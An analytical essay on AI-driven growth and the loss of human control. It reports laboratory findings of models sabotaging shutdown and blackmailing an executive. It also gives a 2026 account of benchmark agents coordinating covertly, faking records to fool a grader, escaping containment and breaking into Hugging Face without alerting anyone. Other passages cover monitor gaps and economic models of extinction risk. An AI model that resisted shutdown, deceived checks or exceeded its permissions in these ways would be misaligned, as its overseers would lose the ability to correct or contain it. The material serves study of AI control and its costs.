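An economy could pay to keep people able to take decisions back from AI agents. Suppose it spent 5 percent of its output on independent auditors, staff who could still do the work, and regular drills in which those staff took over. Its usable output would be 5 percent lower, but it could grow at the same rate. At 10 percent growth a year, it would reach any given level of output about six and a half months later than an economy without these precautions. The 5 percent might have to rise as agents became harder to check, but a country could easily accept a delay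 of this size.

A single firm might drop these precautions if its rivals spent nothing on them, because when profit margins are thin, a 5 percent cost disadvantage could put it out of business. Every firm might drop its own precautions for this reason, even if it wanted all firms to keep them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that pressures like these could permanently deprive humanity of power even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to work and think for them. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. Even cruel governments in the past relied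 on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, but governments would no longer face that limit if AI did the work.

Firms have several reasons to replace people with AI. A rival that lets AI make decisions may act faster and better. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also follow minimum wage and safety laws and pay social contributions for their workers, but few such rules apply to AI. People may stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to do without AI later.

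In relative disempowerment, one of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, people stay well off but direct less and less of what the economy does. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario shows how this could begin. In it, Korinek and colleagues project that labour's share of income would fall from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, while GDP would end 32 percent above its path without AI. Workers as a group would then earn about as much as without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.59, compared with 0.60), and all other income would be about 80 percent higher. People would still own the capital that earned this income, so nobody would have lost control to a machine yet, but those who lived on wages would have much less say in what firms produced.

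In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. For example, AI systems and the firms that run them might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

The state could change in a similar way. A government that raised most of its money from AI profits would depend less on its citizens' work and have less reason to give them a say. In culture, AI systems could replace people as artists and even as companions, and so influence which ideas spread. Changes in one area would make changes in the others harder to resist. Firms that profited from replacing people could use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible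 plan for stopping it.

The first steps of this argument are the most convincing, because firms already have reasons to supervise less. The claim about the state is less certain. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, which suggests established institutions can survive when a government depends less on taxing wages. But oil can't replace police officers, soldiers and civil servants, so Norway's government still needs its citizens in ways that a government with very capable AI might not.

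Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that societies usually resist a slide towards disaster. He says the theory of gradual disempowerment includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out the protests, political movements and conflicts that could slow or reverse the process. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by making customers withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major political conflict before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

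Jedlička's argument is a fair criticism of any account in which the outcome seems inevitable. But Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and conclude that people might not manage to, because AI would also be weakening the political and cultural means of resisting it. Conflict wouldn't necessarily help people keep control, either. Two rival states might hand military decisions to AI sooner because each feared the other. Jedlička's argument makes the future harder to predict, but gives no clear reason to think it will be safer.

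Another response is to accept less growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an economy built around endless growth makes advanced AI more dangerous. It proposes capping resource use, treating AI as a common good and favouring tools over agents. In Sytsma's model, choosing tools lowers annual growth by an average of 3.8 percentage points. A country that chose this alone would face the same problem as the careful firm, since its rivals could still choose agents.

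### Other reasons for slow growth

People may never have to choose between double-digit growth and control, because double-digit growth may not happen. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving extremely fast but think growth above 10 percent a year is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that real American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Both are economists, and Imas also works for Google DeepMind.

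They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times larger in 15 years and 100 times larger in 30. Nothing in standard growth theory rules this out, and Moll and Imas say that an ordinary textbook model can produce it. But they think such models rely on five assumptions, all of which have to be true:

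1. Firms automate work quickly across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The second could fail because people want some services from other people. In Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas calls this the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human's involvement. If everything else becomes cheap, customers may spend more of their money on such services, which AI can't speed up much. People would then remain a bottleneck because customers wanted them there, even if nobody was worried about control.

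Chad Jones, a co-author of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, makes a related argument about "weak links", his term for bottleneck tasks that machines can't yet do. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his view that growth will increase only modestly in the medium term, even as AI's abilities keep improving rapidly. According to a Chinese translation of his article, Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links.

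Of the five assumptions, the one about cyber incidents bears most directly on control. Criminals could cause these incidents, and so could AI agents that nobody had told to attack anything, like those that broke into Hugging Face. If such incidents became common and expensive, firms could not grow fast without keeping control of their AI agents.

At 4.7 percent a year, an economy would take about 65 years to become 20 times larger, so for a generation the human decisions in the 100-day project would hardly slow it. But a firm's motive to skip a check depends on how reliable the AI is and what an error costs the firm, not on how fast the economy grows. The company that He and colleagues studied let the share of changes reviewed by a human fall by 21 percentage points, even though the economy wasn't growing explosively.

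## What tests and incidents show about control

A firm that checks less of an AI agent's work relies more on the agent keeping to its instructions. Until 2026, most of the evidence on whether agents do this came from situations researchers had invented. Since then, agents from several companies have broken into the computers of real organisations.

### Shutdown and blackmail in the laboratory

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models let people turn them off. A model worked through a series of simple problems until a message warned that the computer would shut down before the model had finished. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown and kept working. The rate of sabotage varied greatly between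 models. In the worst case it was 97 percent, even though the instructions explicitly said not to interfere.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind objected in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had received two conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added that allowing shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues also found that wording strongly affected whether models resisted, but clearer wording didn't stop every model from doing so. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

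Confusing instructions may well explain much of this resistance better than a drive to survive does. That is only partly reassuring about control, because people often give conflicting instructions at work, and someone who needs to stop an agent in a hurry may not word the order clearly.

Other experiments gave models a reason to harm somebody. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, let 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent. Some models also caused harm when nobody planned to replace them but the firm's plans conflicted with their assigned goal. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage made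 blackmail much rarer but didn't end it.

Critics called the scenarios contrived. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that they had left the models few other options and had put the incriminating facts where a model could hardly miss them. They also knew of no such case in real use at the time. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared such research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human motives into the animals.

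Defenders of the experiments reply that firms will run agents so often that even unusual situations will come up. They can also point out that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 7 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. Artificial tests may therefore understate the danger, but this is weak evidence because a model's remarks about its situation are an imperfect guide to what causes its behaviour.

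### Inside the July break-in

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face in an incident that nobody had scripted. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be solved that way, and the instructions allowed no other method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

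*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

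Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they believed that a grading program would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that files at Hugging Face would show them how to fool this program. OpenAI wasn't using such a program, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

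Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to join, and one vetoed a plan to email a stranger and ask for access to data. Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent alerted a person, and the investigators found at most six records, out of about 1,300, in which an agent considered it.

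Agents had faked entries in about 7 percent of the records. They were practising ways to deceive the grading program and showed little sign of trying to hide from people. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but the investigators may have missed better ones.

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), shows how far people lagged behind.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
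|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 26 June | Became administrators of a shared software service | |
| 4–8 July | Overloaded the service, then set up a new message board | OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on the 13th |
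| 19 July | Became administrators of an OpenAI research cluster | An alarm went off, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

The alarm came 68 days after the first message. The leaders who dealt with the overloaded service in July didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant.

The attack had also mostly stopped before Hugging Face locked the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably ended them. Human intervention therefore doesn't fully explain how the break-in ended, and nobody knows how much further the agents would have gone.

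The investigation covered little after 13 July, and it didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. The investigators also had to let copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material. Those copies made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the copies had lied.

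### Faulty tests and agents that went too far

Headlines about "escaped" AI cover very different events. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) distinguishes the July break-in, in which agents exploited weaknesses in their containment, from cases where someone had set up the test incorrectly.

OpenAI describes a faulty test run by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI companies. Irregular told OpenAI's models to break into a simulated website and told them they had no internet access. In fact, they had access by mistake, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model attacked the real one, apparently taking it for part of the exercise.

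Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July belongs mainly in the same group. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The right remedy depends on what the agent had reason to believe. A model that mistakes a real website for a simulated one is following its instructions, and preparing the test better would prevent the harm. The July agents, however, recognised that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task. Stronger containment might have kept them in, but they would still have been disposed to attack outsiders when they got the chance.

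In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to obtain official answers to problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* ("Gemini AI agents bypassed protection and attacked a real website"), about 40 agents then looked for weaknesses in the live website of Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark. Some also posed as Epoch AI staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one. Nobody had told the agents to attack anything, but telling them never to stop was reckless. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

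The UK AI Security Institute has come closer to measuring how often this happens. In its tests, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). That is 8 percent, though with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 percent. The rate comes from the institute's tests, so an ordinary firm can't use it to predict how often its own agents will misbehave, but the result does show that the behaviour isn't confined to one company's mistake.

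Faulty tests are also relevant to control, even if the model did nothing wrong. In each case, people believed they had cut a system off from the outside world when they hadn't. AI companies and specialist testing firms made these mistakes, and ordinary customers will probably make more of them.

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame AI for ordinary failures. After several large American computer failures in November 2026, the Secretary of Homeland Security said that a contact suspected superintelligence was the cause. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators and the companies traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

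### Evidence that control can work

OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have made the July break-in far less likely, but it hadn't switched them on for these tests. In later experiments on the same benchmark, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning as it works, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is weaker because OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight.

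*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a September incident in which an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access from a training run. The response was much faster than in July, when eight days passed between the start of the break-in and OpenAI's alarm, but an agent can still do a great deal in 2.5 hours.

OpenAI then paused training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

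In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found a different weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

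In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The tests caught the problem before release, but they also showed that one of the world's leading AI companies, two months after the break-in, had built another model it couldn't trust to stay within those limits.

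Anthropic gives a more favourable assessment of its latest model, Claude Opus 5.5, rating the risk from misalignment as "low". But Anthropic sells the model, and its earlier audits missed severe misalignment. The rating is still some evidence, because Anthropic's staff know the model better than any outsider does, but it would be stronger evidence if an independent group had reached it from the same data.

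The Hindustan Times reports a smaller case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November. One of its agents wrote but never ran programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI isn't sure why, but it suspects that training its models to resist malicious instructions may have caused this. If so, a measure meant to keep models under control led one to misbehave in a new way.

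### What the pauses cost

Keeping AI under control has begun to delay work and require extra computing. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the July agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face. The September pause was broader and lasted 11 days, until 1 October.

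Together, the two pauses lasted 25 days, or about a third of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. Some important part of OpenAI's training was paused for longer, because the largest run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended.

Sytsma estimates that each month's delay before agents can replicate costs about 5 percent of a year's GDP. At that rate, the pauses would have cost about 4 percent of a year's GDP if they had delayed such agents everywhere by 25 days. That is a rough upper limit, and the true loss must be far smaller, because only one company paused, much of its other research continued, and its rivals could keep working.

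Monitoring is a continuing cost, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of the computing used by the monitored models. In the earlier example, a contract review costs $100 from a lawyer and $64 from AI. If the whole $64 pays for computing, the same monitoring would raise the price to $76.80 and cut the saving from 36 to 23 percent. If computing makes up only a quarter of the price, the review would cost $67.20 and still save 33 percent, and a customer could easily afford either price.

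AI companies may find it harder to give up speed than money. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This rule works only if staff are willing to interrupt expensive training runs that later turn out to have been harmless.

### How each view reads the record

OpenAI had left its own safeguards off, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that known methods would have prevented the July break-in. They have a harder time explaining what happened inside the company, where some staff saw the warning signs in May but the ordinary channels of a large, well-funded firm failed to pass them on.

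Outsiders learn even less. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the disclosures fully explained the cause. The typical delay is probably longer than 70 days, because the list can't include incidents that companies haven't yet disclosed. The view of AI as normal technology relies on courts and insurers, but they can't judge or price failures they don't know about.

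Researchers who think that design can secure control can point out that OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. Agents had been rewarded for cheating, had rarely learned to give up, and had learned to cooperate with other agents. Unauthorised messages and attempts to probe the infrastructure both became more common during one training run. OpenAI is now rewarding models for reporting broken tasks and stopping safely.

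A corrigible system also has to distinguish authorised corrections from unauthorised ones. One agent had paused because it doubted that it should run code on Hugging Face's computers. Another agent then wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. OpenAI is training its models to distrust such messages, but no one outside the company has established whether this will work. That is one reason METR wants independent investigations of root causes, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains.

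People who expect capable AI to escape control can find some support for instrumental convergence in the attack. An AI classified 66 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as showing a general interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure, though the investigators didn't check the classification carefully. Nobody had told the agents to gather resources. But other agents knowingly wrecked their own runs so that the group could learn from the result, which doesn't look like a drive to survive. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that survival is useful to an agent only while it serves the agent's goal, and that many of these agents believed their tasks were already lost.

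People who expect humans to hand over control gradually may find the investigation itself most striking. Wijk and colleagues say they couldn't have done it in the time they had without AI. They had to use an AI model to find out what the AI agents had done, and the model they used had taken part in the attack.

### From present systems to more capable ones

Suppose people eventually stopped the agents in all 59 incidents on Manifold's list. Even if the next incident were of exactly the same kind, that record couldn't rule out a 5 percent chance of failure, because with that chance people would still stop the agents 59 times in a row about once in 20 tries (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The next incident may also involve a more capable system, and the earlier incidents are a poor guide to whether people could stop it.

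Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in September that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No test has shown that agents can do this. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, calls the break-in a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

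The July agents were also unusually easy to investigate because they discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning and made little effort to hide from people. OpenAI's monitors depend heavily on that openness. They have done well on records from agents that weren't trying to deceive them, which is little evidence that they would catch a system that can plan an attack without writing the plan down.

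## What changes when forecasts include loss of control

A forecaster can calculate how large the chance of losing control would have to be to cancel a forecast gain, even though nobody can work out the actual chance from a list of incidents that people stopped.

### A break-even calculation

In the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios, AI raises American GDP in 2030 by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that losing control would cut output in 2030 to zero, and call the chance of this p. Expected output, as a multiple of output without AI, is then

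(1 − p) × (1 + gain)

AI adds nothing on average when this equals 1, which happens at

p = gain / (1 + gain)

| Scenario | Gain in GDP by 2030 | Chance of losing everything that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Substantial | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| Extreme | 32% | 24% |

A government that accepted risks of this size would be reckless. Few people would take a 7.7 percent chance of death for an 8.3 percent pay rise, but the formula makes that a fair trade because it includes only output, not how much people dislike ruin.

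The calculation also stops in 2030, but a disaster that ended all production would end it in every later year too. How much this matters depends on whether the country could get the gain safely by waiting. If it could get a permanent 8.3 percent gain only by taking the risk now, the comparison would be the same in every later year as in 2030, and the tolerable risk would still be 7.7 percent. If it could get the same gain safely in five years, taking the risk now would add only five years of the gain and endanger all output after that. The tolerable risk would then fall to about 1.1 percent, assuming that output is otherwise constant and later years count for 3 percent less each year. A gain that kept growing after 2030 would raise these figures.

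### How much risk fast growth is worth

Economists account for people's dislike of ruin by measuring utility, or how well off people are, instead of output. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses utility to ask how long people should keep running an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. An economics journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

The answer depends on the coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, each doubling of consumption raises utility by the same amount, so utility can grow without limit. At 2 or 3, each doubling helps less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling.

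Jones also needs to know what people would lose by dying. American agencies value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times what the average American consumed in a year. He calls this ratio v, and it rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. People should keep running the AI as long as

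yearly risk of extinction × v ≤ yearly growth

If AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, people should keep using it until v reaches 10. With log utility, v rises by 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold, so raising v from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a 57 percent increase is enough.

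| Risk aversion | Years of running the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, people shouldn't run the AI at all, whichever coefficient they have, because 2 percent times 6 is more than 10 percent. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up". With log utility, raising the risk figure by one percentage point therefore changes the result from running the AI for 40 years to never running it.

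The same method gives more sensible break-even risks for the three GDP scenarios. If people could consume the whole gain permanently, and a year of life is worth six years' consumption, a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 lowers the tolerable risks from 1.6, 7.7 and 24 percent to about 0.3, 1.3 and 3.9 percent. Log utility gives nearly the same results, at 0.3, 1.3 and 4.4 percent. For gains this small, the tolerable risk depends mostly on the value of life. Risk aversion becomes decisive only when AI would make people many times richer.

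The risk a person would accept also depends on how much she consumes. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of only 2.5, so she would accept the 2 percent yearly risk that the average American should refuse. Jones told SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, that risk-tolerant AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

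### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a single risk that people face when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. He then calculates the largest risk worth taking for three possible rewards.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
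| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption hardly raises the tolerable risk, because utility has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, the average American's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7. If utility would otherwise stay at 6, jumping to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would slowly raise utility towards 7 anyway, which halves the tolerable risk to 7.1 percent.

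The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. People in the model discount each later year by 1 percent for impatience and another 1 percent for the chance of dying first, so a steady stream of utility is worth 50 times one year's amount (1 / 0.02). If the death rate halves, the same stream is worth 66.7 times that amount (1 / 0.015). Since 50 is a quarter less than 66.7, people would accept up to a 25 percent risk of extinction for the longer lives alone, even if AI made nobody richer.

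Halving the death rate raises the tolerable risk by more when future generations count for more. Jones gives them more weight by lowering the discount rate, and considers an AI that brings infinite consumption. At a coefficient of 2, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't change the death rate, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations would live longer too.

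Few people would accept a 91 percent chance of extinction on these terms, which is a reason to doubt how the model adds up lives. It treats the certain death of a tenth of the population and a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equally bad. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference, and that accounting for it could lower the tolerable risks.

The medical argument also assumes that people can get the cures only by taking the risk. If researchers could halve the death rate with AI that people supervise closely, people would live longer either way, and only the extra growth could justify the risk. If supervised research took longer to get there, the medical benefit of taking the risk would be the lives saved in the meantime. That would matter a great deal to many people alive today, but it is much less than the whole benefit of the cures.

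### What safety is worth paying for

Most governments and firms won't choose between adopting AI and banning it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much people should spend to make it safer.

He starts with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as they stayed home and businesses closed. Many experts think advanced AI will bring at least as large a risk of catastrophe over the next decade. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that would be more than 5 percent of GDP a year.

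The sum worth spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

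Such a large sum pays off because lives are worth so much. By the time the danger arrives, the average person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, after discounting. Removing half of a 1 percent risk to it is therefore worth 0.6 of a year's consumption (0.01 × 0.5 × 120). Jones's approximation for whether to spend anything is

share of removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates × years of spending × value of removing the risk > 1

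In the central case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the first dollar would buy only 30 cents' worth, so people should spend nothing.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including an extinction risk from 0 to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. In these simulations, he counted only people alive today. When he added one future generation, the average rose to 18.4 percent and the share of simulations with no spending fell to 15 percent.

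These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't measure how likely it is that spending is worthwhile. The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. People knew during the pandemic that meeting fewer others would reduce infections, but nobody knows how much of the danger from AI a given sum would remove. Jones therefore assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99 percent of the danger, with every value in that range equally likely. If the true figure is close to zero, because money can't quickly buy the ideas that safety needs, spending nothing would be right much more often. Jones also accepts that the 4 percent lost to Covid may not have been the right amount.

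Spending on AI safety would leave people with less to consume, even though GDP might not change, because GDP includes safety researchers' salaries and the computers they use. Spending one percent of GDP on safety, about $850 per American a year, would use up most of the 1.6 percent gain from AI in the modest scenario. The 15.8 percent in Jones's central case is nearly twice the gain in the substantial scenario.

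### Four steps to catastrophe

Jones uses one number for the whole risk. Growiec and Prettner split it into steps in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which makes it possible to see where people lose control. They give a probability to each of four events:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives in the period considered;
- p₂, that it takes over if it arrives;
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human welfare if it takes over; and
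- p₄, that it can't correct its goals later if they were good at first.

A takeover ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment if the AI is misaligned from the start, or if it goes wrong later and won't accept correction. The chance of catastrophe is therefore

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If each step has a probability of 0.5, the total probability is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19 percent. The tree also shows what happens in the other 81 percent.

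| Outcome | Probability if every step is 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI doesn't arrive | 50% |
| It arrives and people stay in charge | 25% |
| It takes over with bad goals | 12.5% |
| It takes over with good goals that later go wrong | 6.25% |
| It takes over and serves people well | 6.25% |

A productivity forecast needs more than the overall chance of catastrophe. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, transformative AI is certain to arrive and has a 30 percent chance of taking over. If it does take over, it is fairly likely to have or develop bad goals, so the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. In another, AI has an 80 percent chance of taking over but probably stays good, so the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. Despite these similar risks, people stay in charge in 70 percent of futures in the first illustration and only 20 percent in the second. A takeover that serves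 people well, which Growiec and Prettner consider the only safe route to explosive growth, is about 10 percent likely in the first and 65 percent likely in the second.

The tree leaves out catastrophes that AI could cause while people stay in charge, such as a government using obedient AI to start a war or oppress its citizens. It also has no branch for a partial or temporary loss of control, such as the July break-in.

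### Why the tolerable risk varies so much

Growiec and Prettner next ask how much risk of immediate extinction people should accept in return for a takeover that might serve them well. In their main example, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, people discount later years at 3 percent, and risk aversion is 1.5. Under these assumptions, people should accept a risk of at most 0.28 percent. (The figure appears as 0.0028 percent in one sentence of the paper, but this is an error, since the table and summary both give 0.28 percent.) People should accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

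With a coefficient of 2, the tolerable risk falls to about 0.001 percent. Jones's second model gave 4.9 percent for the same coefficient. Faster growth can't explain the gap, since even infinite consumption gave him only 7.1 percent.

Most of the difference comes from how highly each paper values life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence, and the results in their table fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times that level. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, subsistence would be little more than a dollar a year. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. People who value their lives that highly would accept almost no risk of death to get richer.

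Putting Jones's figure of six into Growiec and Prettner's calculation, and leaving everything else alone, changes the answers completely.

| Risk aversion | Tolerable risk in their table | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Jones's figure is better supported because it comes from the values governments use to decide how much to spend on road safety or clean air. But those values are based on small risks to individuals, and people may well want more protection against the death of everyone. A reader who thinks so should prefer a lower figure than the right-hand column gives, but would need a separate reason to go as low as 0.28 percent.

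Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world should spend far more on safety depends less on this choice. With log utility, they find that people should give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80 percent. Either sacrifice would be more feasible than it sounds, because the economy would be growing by 30 percent a year. People who gave up 87.5 percent would return to today's consumption in about seven years.

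### Fast growth under human control

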